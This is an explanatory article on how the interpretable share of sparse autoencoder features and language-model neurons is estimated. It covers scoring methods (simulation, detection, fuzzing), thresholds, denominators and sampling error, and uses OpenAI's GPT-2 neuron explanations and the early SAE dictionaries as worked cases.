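# Estimating and reporting the interpretable share of sparse autoencoder features

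## What an interpretable share is and how it is estimated

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers attach to a larger one, usually a language model, to break the larger network's internal activity into parts that people can name. These parts are called features. One feature might activate on words from mathematics, such as "integral" and "algebra", and another on misspellings such as "freind". Many features have no such obvious subject, so people who train or publish an SAE often report what proportion of its features make sense. This proportion is the interpretable share. It depends partly on the SAE and partly on the test used to measure it. Typically, one language model writes a description of each feature, another checks the description, and someone decides how good the result must be for the feature to count as interpretable.

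### From activations to features

When a language model processes text, each layer turns every token (a word or a piece of one) into a long list of numbers, the activation. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, the list has 2,304 entries. Reading single neurons rarely gets one far, because most of them are polysemantic: they activate in contexts that have little in common. An SAE rewrites the activation in a longer list where, with luck, each entry stands for one thing. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, give the standard form:

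$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The first equation is the encoder. It multiplies the activation $x$ by a learned matrix, adds a learned offset and sets every negative result to zero (the ReLU). The result, $f$, is the sparse code. Each entry of $f$ is one feature, and its value is how strongly the feature is active on that token. The second equation is the decoder, which rebuilds the activation by adding up one fixed direction per active feature, each scaled by the feature's strength. The code has many more entries than the activation (about seven times as many for a 16,384-feature dictionary on Gemma 2 2B), but typically fewer than 1% of them are nonzero for any one input.

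Training pulls in two directions at once, as the loss function in Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, makes plain:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The second penalises the total amount of feature activity, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between the two. Neither term rewards a feature for being understandable. Researchers adopted sparsity as a proxy for understandability because nobody has a list of the "true" features to train against. How often the proxy works is an empirical question.

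The reconstruction is never exact. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of tests for comparing SAEs, measures the error $x - \hat{x}$ directly. It also replaces $x$ with $\hat{x}$ while the language model runs and measures how much worse the model predicts the next token. The score is 1 if the predictions are no worse and 0 if they are as bad as when the activation is set to zero. The error belongs to no feature, so some of the model's activity would remain undescribed even if every feature in the dictionary had a perfect description.

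According to Kim and colleagues, a dictionary usually has between 16,384 and 262,144 features. At five minutes a feature, one person would need about 1,400 hours for the smallest of these and about eleven working years for the largest, and that covers only one SAE on one layer. Studies that rely on human readers therefore tend to look at around a hundred features. Automated methods can cover far more. The research group EleutherAI estimated in July 2024 that describing and scoring 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost about $1,300 with an open model, compared with around $200,000 for earlier automated methods.

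### Explaining and scoring one feature

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced the automated procedure in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, where they had GPT-4 describe and score the neurons of GPT-2. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) adapted it to SAEs in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, and their version is convenient to follow. Suppose a feature activates on the word "degrees" when it refers to temperature but not when it refers to university qualifications.

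The researcher first runs a large body of text through the model and the SAE and records where the feature activates. A language model, the explainer, then receives a set of activating passages, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed, and writes a short description. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens of web text and gave the explainer 40 passages of 32 tokens each. For the invented feature, a good description would be "the word 'degrees' in statements of temperature".

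The quality of a description depends on which passages the explainer is given. One feature in their study activated most strongly on "buffer" and more weakly on "buff" and "Buffy". The explainer described buffers when given only the strongest passages, and that description scored 0.74 on the detection test explained below. When it was given passages from the feature's whole activation range, its description also mentioned the other two words and scored 0.93.

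The next step is to choose test passages that the explainer has not seen, including some that activate the feature (positives) and some that don't (negatives). Paulo and colleagues took 100 of each, spreading the positives evenly over ten bands of activation strength so that weak activations counted as much as strong ones. Finally, a scorer, usually a second language model, uses the description to predict the feature's behaviour on the test passages. Three ways of asking for that prediction are common.

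**Simulation.** The scorer predicts an activation for every token, and the score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted values $\hat{a}_t$ and the real ones $a_t$. In the form that Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, takes from OpenAI's code, the sum runs over all tokens of all test passages together:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

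The correlation ranges from −1 to 1, and guessing gives 0. For example, a feature might have real activations of 0, 0, 2, 8, 0, 0 on the sentence "It was forty degrees outside today". A scorer with a careful description of the feature predicts 10 on "degrees" and 0 elsewhere, for a correlation of 0.97. A scorer with the broader description "the word 'degrees'" would make the same prediction and get the same score. The scores differ only when the test includes a sentence like "She holds two degrees in law", where the feature does not activate. Over both sentences, the careful description still scores 0.97, while the broader one falls to 0.64. EleutherAI has criticised simulation in general for favouring descriptions that are too broad.

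**Detection.** Here the scorer sees whole passages, with nothing marked, and says for each whether the feature activates in it. Chen scores the answers by balanced accuracy:

$$\text{BA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{positives answered yes}}{\text{all positives}} + \frac{\text{negatives answered no}}{\text{all negatives}}\right)$$

Balanced accuracy is the average of a scorer's accuracy on positive and negative passages, so random guessing gives 0.5. If the scorer correctly accepts 90 of 100 passages about temperature and correctly rejects 80 of 100 others, its balanced accuracy is 0.85. This measure is useful because test sets often have unequal numbers of positives and negatives. EleutherAI's test set had 50 positives and 20 negatives, so a scorer that accepted every passage would be right 71% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be 0.5.

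Some papers compute detection differently. The SAEBench score, as Wang and colleagues write it out, is the fraction of correct answers, so its chance level depends on the mix of passages. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) uses the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random positive gets a higher rating than a random negative (0.5 by chance). A detection score of 0.8 can therefore refer to the measure above, the fraction of correct answers, or the AUC.

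**Fuzzing.** The scorer again judges one passage at a time, but some tokens are marked, and it must decide whether they fit the description. In the temperature sentence, the right answer is yes if "degrees" is marked and no if "outside" is marked. The formula and chance level are the same as for detection. EleutherAI originally made negative examples by marking the wrong tokens in activating passages. In the setup Chen describes, the negative examples are passages where the feature does not activate, with marks added.

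Picking negatives at random, as people usually do, weakens both detection and fuzzing. Most features activate on less than 0.1% of text, as Paulo and colleagues point out, so a random negative will rarely contain the word at issue. Suppose one of the 100 negatives for the invented feature mentions law degrees. The sloppy description then gets every positive and 99 of the negatives right, for a detection score of 0.995. If all 100 negatives had been about university degrees, the same description would have scored 0.5.

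The scoring methods also give conflicting results on real features. Paulo and colleagues report that one feature, described as verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, because the description picked out the right tokens but was too vague about the contexts in which the feature activates on them. Another, for web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, because simulation also required the scorer to identify which parts of the address were active. Across 800 descriptions, the rank correlation between simulation and detection was only 0.44. On a smaller set, fuzzing correlated best with human ratings, at 0.69, compared with about 0.6 for simulation and detection. This is some reason to prefer fuzzing, but not enough to treat its scores as ground truth.

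### From scores to a share

Given a score $s_i$ for each of $n$ sampled features and a threshold $\tau$, the interpretable share is a simple average of passes:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[s_i \geq \tau]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the feature reaches the threshold and 0 if it doesn't. Each feature counts once, however often it activates (weighting features by frequency is possible and gives a different figure). Somebody has to make four choices before the formula returns a number: the denominator, meaning the set of features the share is about; the sample drawn from that set; the scorer, together with its test passages; and the threshold.

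The denominator is the part of an interpretable share that is easiest to overlook. In a dictionary of 1,000 features, for example, 100 might be dead, meaning they never activate on the evaluation text. Another 150 might activate too rarely to provide enough passages for describing and testing them. If the remaining 750 are scored and 450 reach the threshold, the interpretable share is 60% of scored features, 50% of features that aren't dead, or 45% of the whole dictionary.

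| Denominator | Features | Passing | Interpretable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored features | 750 | 450 | 60% |
| Live features (all but the dead) | 900 | 450 | 50% |
| All features | 1,000 | 450 | 45% |

All three figures are correct. The first measures how likely a feature is to pass if it has enough data to test, and the last measures how much of the dictionary people can interpret. Readers can be misled if a paper computes the first and they mistake it for the last.

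The invented numbers are not extreme. In a dictionary of 131,000 features on Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found that on average 15% of features per layer never activated on their 10 million tokens and 30% activated no more than 200 times. On text closer to the SAE's training data, those shares fell to 1% and 15%. So the "live" denominator depends on the evaluation text as well as the SAE.

Filtering features before scoring can also narrow the population a share describes, though less obviously. *ScopeSAE* (2026) scores 100 features drawn from those that met an activation threshold and a minimum number of contexts. It reports a mean score rather than a share, but either figure would describe only the features that passed the filter. Van der Ben and colleagues wanted about 250 active features per experiment and drew 300 candidates from one model and 2,000 from another to get them. If both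 draws hit the target, a share of scored features would cover about five in six candidates in the first model and one in eight in the second. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) is stricter and divides by all 1,000 features it sampled.

Under its pass criterion, one coherent semantic or functional concept must fit at least six of ten strong activations of a feature, and no surface pattern, such as an exact word, can explain them equally well. A feature that activated on every "degrees" regardless of meaning would fail this test, even though it would be perfectly predictable and would easily pass detection.

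A numerical threshold needs to be reported with the chance level. Paulo and colleagues gave their scorer random descriptions and got a median of 0.51 on both detection and fuzzing, about what guessing should give. But a quarter of the features scored 0.58 or more on detection with these random descriptions, so a threshold of 0.58 would have produced an interpretable share of 25%. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) sets its threshold at 50% accuracy in predicting which held-out tokens activate a feature. Only about a fifth of the features reached it, so the test was harder than a coin toss, and its 50% is hardly comparable to a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

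Then there is plain sampling error. A share estimated from $n$ randomly drawn features has a standard error of

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}\,(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

and about 95% of such samples land within 1.96 standard errors of the true value. For a share of 60% from 200 features the standard error is 3.5 points, so the margin is plus or minus 7: the data are compatible with anything from 53% to 67%. With 100 features the margin is nearly 10 points, and getting it down to 3 takes about 1,000. The size of the dictionary hardly enters into it, since 200 features tell one about as much about 262,144 as about 16,384.

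*Size Doesn't Matter* compares three SAE designs, using 1,000 features from each, and finds interpretable shares of 20.1%, 21.3% and 19.2%. If the samples are treated as simple random draws, each figure has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, and the paper rightly calls the designs matched.

This margin covers only the error from randomly sampling features. Each feature's score is also noisy. *C²R* (2026), which proposes a training method for SAEs, has a judge predict activations on 15 unseen samples per feature. One changed answer moves a feature's accuracy by almost 7 points, which can be enough to move it across a threshold.

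### When no description passes

In the worked example, 300 features received a score and failed. They may still be interpretable, because the test showed only that this scorer could not predict each feature well enough from the one description this explainer wrote after seeing the passages it happened to get.

A low score alone does not show whether the description or the feature is at fault. In *FADE*, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) show a feature for the expression "under someone's belt" that the explainer had described as "belt". Text written to match that description did not activate the feature much, even though the feature is very coherent. Another feature in the same study reacted strongly to "each" but also to many unrelated words, so rewording its description would not help much. Kim and colleagues label the two cases differently. They record missed syntax or missed context when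 the explainer overlooked a shared pattern, and noisy activation, which they attribute to the SAE, when the activating passages have nothing in common.

The examples can be at fault too. For one feature in Paulo and colleagues' study, passages from the whole activation range led the explainer to a muddle about prepositions, articles and possession, with a detection score of 0.54. From the strongest passages it wrote a description about food and leftovers, and the score rose to 0.89. (This is the reverse of what happened with "buffer", which is why no single rule for choosing passages is safe.)

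Other features have a pattern in their effect on the model's output. EleutherAI found one that activated on a jumble of function words and punctuation, in which the explainer found no pattern. The feature made the model more likely to produce "she", "her" and "herself". All three scores above are based on when a feature activates, so they can easily miss this kind of pattern. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) adds a small piece of evidence that automated scores can miss interpretable features. A human reader looked at eight randomly chosen features that scored 0.6 or less but activated reliably on newly generated text, and most looked interpretable.

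The interpretable share is not a lower bound on the true share, because some errors also raise it. The imprecise description of "degrees" passes with a score of 0.995, and scorers make mistakes whose rate can only be measured by comparison with human judgement. Some researchers test interpretability without descriptions by asking a judge to pick the odd passage out of a set (intruder detection). This removes the explainer's errors from the estimate but not the judge's.

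One good description is enough to show that a feature has a pattern, but a feature may still have one even if every description tried so far has failed. If a second explainer found good descriptions for 60 of the 300 failures, the interpretable share of scored features would rise from 60% to 68% with no change to the SAE.

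## OpenAI's explanations of GPT-2 neurons and the 0.8 threshold

Automated scoring began with neurons rather than SAE features. In May 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 describe every neuron in the feed-forward layers of GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. These neurons are part of the model itself, with 6,400 in each of 48 layers, so the interpretable share has a clear denominator of 307,200 neurons.

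*The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes OpenAI's procedure. OpenAI ran 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens through GPT-2 XL and picked out the five that activated a given neuron most strongly. GPT-4 read those five, with the activation listed beside every token, and wrote a short description of the neuron. GPT-4 then used the description to predict the neuron's activations, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

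The scoring set had ten excerpts, five with top activations and five drawn at random. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, give two reasons for the mixture. The first is that neurons activate so rarely that random text alone contains too few activations to score. The second is that a polysemantic neuron may have no simple description, and the team wanted to know how well the method would work if polysemanticity were solved. The score is therefore weighted heavily towards a neuron's behavior at its strongest activations.

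### How many neurons reached 0.8

Most scores were low. The average in layer 10 was 0.147, according to Atkinson and Feucht, and deeper layers scored lower. Lee and colleagues had GPT-4 write new descriptions for ten random neurons per layer, scored them with a cheaper simulator and got an average of 0.12. The 1,000 highest-scoring neurons in OpenAI's data were mostly in the early layers.

OpenAI announced "over 1,000 neurons" with a score of at least 0.8. Exactly 1,000 would be 0.33% of the 307,200 neurons in total. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, an audit by Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), refers to the same group as the "top 0.6%". They counted about 1,700 neurons at 0.8 or above, which is 0.55% of the total. OpenAI's figure was a round lower bound. The interpretable share at this threshold is thus a little over half a percent of all neurons.

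OpenAI's announcement says that, according to GPT-4, a description with a score of 0.8 accounts for most of the neuron's top-activating behaviour. It gives no reason for choosing 0.8 over 0.7 or 0.9. "Most" could naturally mean more than half of the variance in activation. The share of variance that a linear fit accounts for is the square of the correlation, so 0.8 corresponds to 64%, and any score above 0.71 would count as "most". According to Atkinson and Feucht, a score of 0.718 is higher than the scores of roughly 98.5% of the neurons. With "most" read this way, about 1.5% of the neurons would therefore have met the threshold, nearly three times the share at 0.8. Lee and colleagues used an even lower threshold, calling neurons "interpretable" if OpenAI's stored score exceeded 0.35.

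OpenAI was open about all this in its announcement, which states that "the vast majority of our explanations score poorly", that most of the well-explained neurons are not very interesting, and that GPT-4 failed to understand many interesting neurons. OpenAI also warned that a high-scoring description could do very badly on unfamiliar kinds of text, because it only describes a correlation. The paper's title, however, could give readers the impression that GPT-4 had explained GPT-2.

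The stored scores also have a small defect, because OpenAI ran the GPT-2 models with a slightly different activation function from the original one. OpenAI disclosed this in August 2023, in a notice that the software index Ecosyste.ms reproduces. For GPT-2 small, the median error in a neuron's activation was 0.009, and 1% of the errors exceeded 0.084. The notice gives no figures for GPT-2 XL. A few neurons with scores close to 0.8 may be on the wrong side of the threshold, but errors as small as those in GPT-2 small are unlikely to change the overall results.

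### An audit of the neurons that passed

Huang and colleagues randomly sampled 300 of the 1,700 neurons and tested whether their descriptions were true. They interpreted each description more strictly, as a claim that the neuron has a positive activation on every string the description picks out and on no others. This claim is false if the neuron fails to activate on one of those strings or activates on any other string, and they needed separate test sentences to check for each error.

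For the first, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the description and wrote a sentence around each. Given "words expressing appreciation, importance, or overlooking", for example, its list ran from "grateful" to "forgive". For the second, the researchers searched a large corpus for strings that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether each one fit the description. They checked the results by hand, found over 95% of the sentences valid and removed the bad and ambiguous ones. The two measures are:

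$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{fitting strings that activate the neuron}}{\text{all fitting strings}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{activating strings that fit}}{\text{all activating strings}}$$

The descriptions had an average precision of 0.64 and an average recall of 0.50. On average, about a third of the strings they covered did not activate the neuron, and they missed half of the strings that did. The mean F1 score, which combines precision and recall as a harmonic mean, was 0.56. Descriptions paired with random neurons scored zero, so the original descriptions do contain information about their neurons.

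One neuron had the description "days of the week". It activated on days that followed the word "on", but not on a sentence that began with "Thursday", and it also activated on "Google" and "Facebook" after "on". Another, described as responding to "small or minor changes", responded about as strongly to "major", "enormous" and "profound". The researchers inspected 100 descriptions with recall errors and found at least six that had missed antonyms in this way. More often, the missed strings were unrelated to the description but formed a coherent concept of their own, as one would expect of polysemantic neurons.

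OpenAI's claim about 0.8 covered only top-activating behaviour, whereas Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero. This difference makes the low recall much less surprising. It doesn't explain the precision errors, because counting weak activations makes high precision easier to achieve. Even so, the neuron did not activate at all on 36% of the strings that fit the explanation.

Vague wording may explain some of the precision errors. Over 30% of OpenAI's descriptions contain the phrase "related to", and it is unclear exactly which strings count as "mentions of pizza and related food items". GPT-3.5 may have applied such phrases more broadly than GPT-4 did. Descriptions of form, such as spelling, had a precision of 0.78, against 0.62 for the rest, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

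Huang and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.1 between the F1 score and OpenAI's score. All 300 neurons had OpenAI scores between 0.8 and 1, so this correlation is little evidence of how the two scores relate across the whole range. A neuron at 0.8 may well have a much better description than a neuron at 0.2, but the audit included no low-scoring neurons to compare. The correlation does suggest that raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 would not have yielded more accurate descriptions.

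### How a high correlation can go with modest precision

Huang and colleagues explain the gap with an invented neuron that activates only on "2000", which the explainer describes as "year 2000 and 2001". In a test built from this description, with equal numbers of sentences about the two years, the neuron activates on only half the sentences, so the description's precision is 0.5.

OpenAI's ten excerpts would probably give it a perfect score. The five top-activating excerpts all contain "2000", where the description is right. The mistake can only show if "2001" turns up, most likely in one of the five random excerpts. If a proportion $p$ of all excerpts mention that year, the chance of this is

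$$1 - (1-p)^5 \approx 5p$$

which is about 0.5% if one excerpt in a thousand mentions it. In the other 99.5% of tests the simulated and real activations agree on every token.

Even a test that detects the mistake lowers the score only slightly. Suppose "2000" appears once in each of the five top excerpts and activations are simply on or off. The ten excerpts have 640 tokens, five of them active. If one random excerpt mentions "2001", the simulator marks six tokens instead of five, and the correlation falls from 1 to 0.91. With two such excerpts it is 0.84. The score drops below 0.8 only if at least three of the five random excerpts mention "2001".

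A short approximation shows why. For on-off activations that are rare, the correlation on a given set of tokens is close to

$$r \approx \sqrt{\text{precision} \times \text{recall}}$$

where both quantities refer to that same set. With perfect recall, a precision of 0.64 is enough for a correlation of 0.8. So the threshold itself tolerates a description that is wrong about a third of what it covers, before any question of sampling arises. Put in the audit's own averages, 0.64 and 0.50, and the formula gives 0.57, well short of a pass. This is only a rough comparison, since real activations are graded and strong ones count for more in a correlation. But it suggests that many of these neurons passed because the ten excerpts seldom contained the cases on which their descriptions fail.

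The problem is mostly the choice of excerpts. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) points out that checking a description against a neuron's top activations measures only recall, not precision. Its proposed fix still uses the correlation coefficient as the metric. Random excerpts can test precision, but five are far too few for a description whose false predictions concern rare words.

### Whether the neurons do what their descriptions suggest

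A description can be accurate about when a neuron activates without explaining how the activation affects the model's output. Huang and colleagues tested for this effect by swapping activations between prompts. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2000 is" with 2001. They recorded a neuron's activation on that prompt, then ran "The year after 2023 is" with the recorded value in place of the neuron's own. If the neuron encodes the year, the model should answer 2001 instead of 2024.

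They ran tests of this kind on common concepts such as numbers, verbs and locations, which cover about 80,000 of OpenAI's descriptions (27%). Because a single neuron rarely has much effect, they swapped whole groups, ranked by the score of the relevant description, and compared them with random groups of the same size. On most tasks, the neurons GPT-4 had picked out affected the answer no more than random ones. Neurons for numbers had more effect than random ones, but much less than neurons chosen directly for activating on the right tokens. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons chosen this way accounted for 80% of the effect.

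The information was therefore present in the neurons, but OpenAI's scores were a poor guide to which neurons carried it. This finding applies to the descriptions in general, since the test did not single out the neurons above 0.8. It also doesn't refute OpenAI's claims, because OpenAI stated in its announcement that the method explains a neuron's activation as a function of the input text and does not cover downstream effects. The team had also devised a causal score, which replaces a neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measures how far the model's output shifts. According to Atkinson and Feucht, this score took a lot of computation, and the team mostly used the correlation after finding it a reasonable proxy. The swapping results suggest that this was optimistic, although the two tests differ, since keeping the output roughly as it was is easier than moving it to a particular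 new answer.

A description that passes the 0.8 threshold is therefore not reliable enough for choosing which neurons to change when editing a model. The descriptions are still useful as a first guess at what a neuron responds to.

### Scores rise with effort

The count of 1,700 also depends on how much effort OpenAI put into the explanations. OpenAI reports that scores rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and then revised its description using the neuron's activations on them. Larger explainer models also raised the average score, although the gains came slowly and even GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions than people did. Both changes would move neurons across a fixed threshold without any change to GPT-2 itself.

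The prompt also affects scores, at least with a weaker explainer. Lee and colleagues replaced OpenAI's long list of tokens and activations with plain text followed by a list of the most active tokens. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, the average score on random neurons rose from 0.096 to 0.125. With GPT-4, the new prompt made no significant difference. Their data also give reason for caution about reusing stored scores. Neurons that OpenAI had scored above 0.35 averaged only 0.23 when Lee and colleagues generated and scored new GPT-4 descriptions with OpenAI's own prompt. Their weaker simulator, GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, probably explains some of the drop. Some of it is regression to the mean, because the neurons were selected for high scores on a noisy test.

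Later work by the research organisation Transluce shows most clearly how much a single attempt can miss. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) sampled several descriptions for each neuron of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, and kept the best. For one neuron, five descriptions scored 0.01, 0.04, 0.08, 0.28 and 0.86. The best description was that the neuron activates on word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", while the others were about things like technical terms or mentions of stability. Whether this neuron passes a threshold of 0.8 therefore depends on which description the explainer happens to write.

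If each attempt has a probability $q$ of producing a passing description, and attempts are independent, then the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts passes is

$$1 - (1-q)^k$$

With $q = 0.2$, that is 20% for one attempt, 67% for five and over 99% for 25, the number Choi and colleagues used for their published database. They found that the best score rises with $k$ almost exactly as a power law. Part of such a rise can be luck, because the highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high. A fair final score requires testing the chosen description on fresh text. Choi and colleagues set aside separate validation and test text. Their chosen descriptions averaged 0.61, compared with 0.55 for human-written descriptions.

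Changing what GPT-4 had to describe produced a much larger gain. In the 2023 work, the OpenAI team also started from random directions in layer 10, each a weighted combination of neurons, and alternated between describing a direction and adjusting it to fit the description better. Atkinson and Feucht report that these directions reached an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's own neurons. The procedure optimises the score itself, so the comparison favours the directions. Still, the result suggested that neurons were a large part of the problem and that other units might be easier to describe. Before the end of 2023, Cunningham and colleagues and Bricken and colleagues had applied simulation scoring to SAE features. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) lists both groups among the method's early adopters.

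## The first sparse autoencoder dictionaries and the choice of which activations to score

Two papers from 2023 argued that SAE features are easier to interpret than neurons. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic) studied a tiny language model that the group had trained for the purpose. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues) studied Pythia, a family of small open models. Both groups adapted OpenAI's scoring method and found that features score higher than neurons or other directions, but neither reported an interpretable share. How much higher features score, and whether a given feature would reach a threshold, depend on which of their activations are scored.

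### A human rubric for the whole activation range

Anthropic's model had a single layer with 512 feed-forward neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs of several sizes on this layer and looked most closely at one with 4,096 features.

*Towards Monosemanticity* relied on human judgement because its authors trusted it more than any metric. One of them, Adam Jermyn, scored a random set of features and neurons blind. He interpreted each one from the text that activated it and the next tokens it made more likely. He then gave up to 3 points for his confidence in the interpretation, 5 for how well the strongly activating tokens fit it, 3 for how well the promoted next tokens fit it, and 3 for how specific it was. He added one point if some promoted tokens didn't fit but had clearly smaller effects than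 those that did. A feature with full marks for its promoted tokens could not earn this extra point, so the maximum was 14.

The team had noticed that many polysemantic neurons seem to have one meaning when people read only the strongest examples. So they divided the range from zero to a feature's maximum activation into eleven equal intervals, sampled evenly from them, and scored each interval separately against the overall interpretation. Jermyn scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. The median feature interval got 12 points, while the median neuron got 0, meaning that he couldn't form a hypothesis.

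The authors considered a feature quite interpretable, "very subjectively", if it scored above 8. The median was 12, so at least half of the feature intervals scored above 8. A more precise share would be uncertain, because intervals from the same feature are not independent. If half of the 162 units were features, the margin of error on a share of features would be about 11 percentage points either way. The blinding may also have been imperfect, because on random text the neurons were active on nearly half of all tokens and the features on about an eighth, and an experienced rater may have noticed the difference. Neither problem comes close to explaining the gap between the median scores, which were 12 for features and 0 for neurons.

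The team drew the scored features from the 3,636 that remained after they removed 168 dead features and another 292 that activated on fewer than one example in a million. In their experience, almost none of the very rare features were interpretable and almost all of the others were. They regarded the rare cluster as an artefact of training. Removing it made little difference here, but the same rule could remove a large part of another dictionary. In a replication that Bricken and colleagues published alongside their paper, Neel Nanda found more than half of his features in a cluster that activated less than once in 10,000 tokens.

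For a larger sample, Anthropic's Claude 2 described each feature from 49 short examples and predicted its activations on 60 new ones. Of those 60, six came from the top of the feature's activation range, 24 came from weaker intervals, ten were random text, and twenty contained the feature's top-activating tokens in other contexts. Those twenty would reveal when a description is too broad, such as "the word 'degrees'" for a feature that responds to that word only in a particular context. Features again scored well above neurons. Claude also judged whether particular next tokens fit each description, and was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

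### Strong passages and random passages

Cunningham and colleagues scored 150 SAE features against equal numbers of individual activation coordinates, random directions, and components from principal component analysis and independent component analysis (ICA). The SAE features scored much higher in the early layers. ICA did about as well by layer 4, and the SAE features had hardly any advantage in the final layer.

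These SAEs worked on the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to. Its individual coordinates were no more interpretable than random directions, and there is little reason to expect them to mean anything. If a comparison with "neurons" uses these coordinates, SAE features can score higher without being very interpretable.

The absolute scores were also modest, although the paper's title calls the features "highly interpretable". The first five features of the layer 1 dictionary, listed without selection, scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. None is near OpenAI's 0.8. Five features are far too few to estimate a share, but they illustrate how a dictionary can beat every baseline while many of its features would fail a demanding threshold.

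These scores come from OpenAI's test of five strongly activating fragments and five random ones, with GPT-3.5 instead of GPT-4 as the scorer. The authors drew the random fragments only from those in which the feature's activation varied, and they skipped any feature with fewer than 20 such fragments among 50,000. They warn that this could exclude more than half of a dictionary's features for feed-forward layers.

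Cunningham and colleagues recognised that a mixture of very strong and mostly weak activations is fairly easy to predict, so they repeated the scoring with random fragments only. All the scores fell considerably, but the SAE features still scored higher than the baselines, most clearly in the early layers. They argue that random text would be the true test if there were enough of it, but that 640 tokens will contain few strong activations of all but the most common features. They therefore think the random-only scores are too low, especially for SAE features, which are sparser than the baselines.

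Bricken and colleagues tried to solve the problem by giving each test token the weight it would have in ordinary text. Many features' scores then dropped to nearly zero, while the neurons' scores changed less. Reweighting sharply lowers a rare feature's score if its description is slightly too broad. Suppose a feature activates on one token in 10,000, and its description covers all of those tokens but also 1% of the others. In a test with equal numbers of active and inactive tokens, the correlation between on-off predictions and on-off activations is 0.99. In ordinary text, false alarms outnumber true activations by a hundred to one, and the correlation is 0.10.

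The description is equally good in both cases. It helps someone who sees the feature activate understand why, but it is nearly useless for predicting where in a large body of text the feature will activate, because 99 of every 100 predictions will be wrong. The authors preferred the unweighted scores, partly because the weighted ones reward descriptions of what a feature does not activate on.

### How a feature passes on its strongest activations

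The choice of activating passages can matter as much as the balance between activating and non-activating ones. For example, a hypothetical feature might have activations from 0 to 10. The strongest fifth of its activations are above 2, and all of those passages are about chess. Below 2, only one passage in ten is about chess, and the rest have nothing in common. An explainer that reads the strongest passages would label the feature "chess".

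Suppose the scorer applies this description perfectly and none of the negatives mention chess. If a proportion $c$ of the positives are about chess, the detection score is

$$\text{BA} = \frac{1 + c}{2}$$

and a threshold of 0.8 requires $c$ to be at least 0.6. Three ways of choosing the positives give three different results:

| Positives | About chess | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest activations only | 100% | 1.00 |
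| Evenly spaced by strength, from 0 to 10 | 82% | 0.91 |
| Equal numbers from each tenth of the activations | 28% | 0.64 |

The feature passes comfortably on its strongest activations but fails the last test. It still passes on the sample in the middle row, which also covers the full range.

The difference arises because features usually have many weak activations and few strong ones. Evenly spaced sampling, which Bricken and colleagues used, takes four fifths of the passages from the strongest fifth of this feature's activations. Paulo and colleagues took equal numbers from each tenth, so most of their positives would be weak. Readers therefore need to know how a researcher spread the passages across the range, not just that the passages covered it.

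Real features show milder versions of the pattern. Anthropic's dictionary has a feature for Arabic script, which makes up 98% of the tokens where the feature's activation exceeds 5, but only 25% where it is barely active. Over all its activations, the figure is 81%. Cunningham and colleagues show a more extreme case in a single coordinate of the residual stream, where apostrophes account for many of the strongest activations but very few of the middle and lower ones.

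Bricken and colleagues make a reasonable argument for giving strong activations more weight. In a one-layer model, a feature's effect on the output is roughly proportional to its activation, so they think it matters most to interpret the large activations correctly. If the chess feature's strong activations average 5 and its weak ones 0.5, chess passages are 28% of its activations but account for 74% of the total strength. They concede that the argument is less secure for larger models. They also suggest that weak activations may look inconsistent because the SAE has learned a direction slightly different from the one it should have found. On this view, a top-only score can still be useful if it is used only to make claims about strong activations.

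### How much the choice changes real scores

Paulo and colleagues measured part of this effect on more than 500 features of Gemma 2 9B. They kept the test fixed and varied only the passages the explainer read. Descriptions from the strongest passages had a median detection score of 0.72, against 0.74 for descriptions from the whole range. For fuzzing, the medians were 0.73 and 0.77. On a third measure, which compares numerical representations of the description and the passages, descriptions from the strongest passages scored higher, at 0.70 against 0.68.

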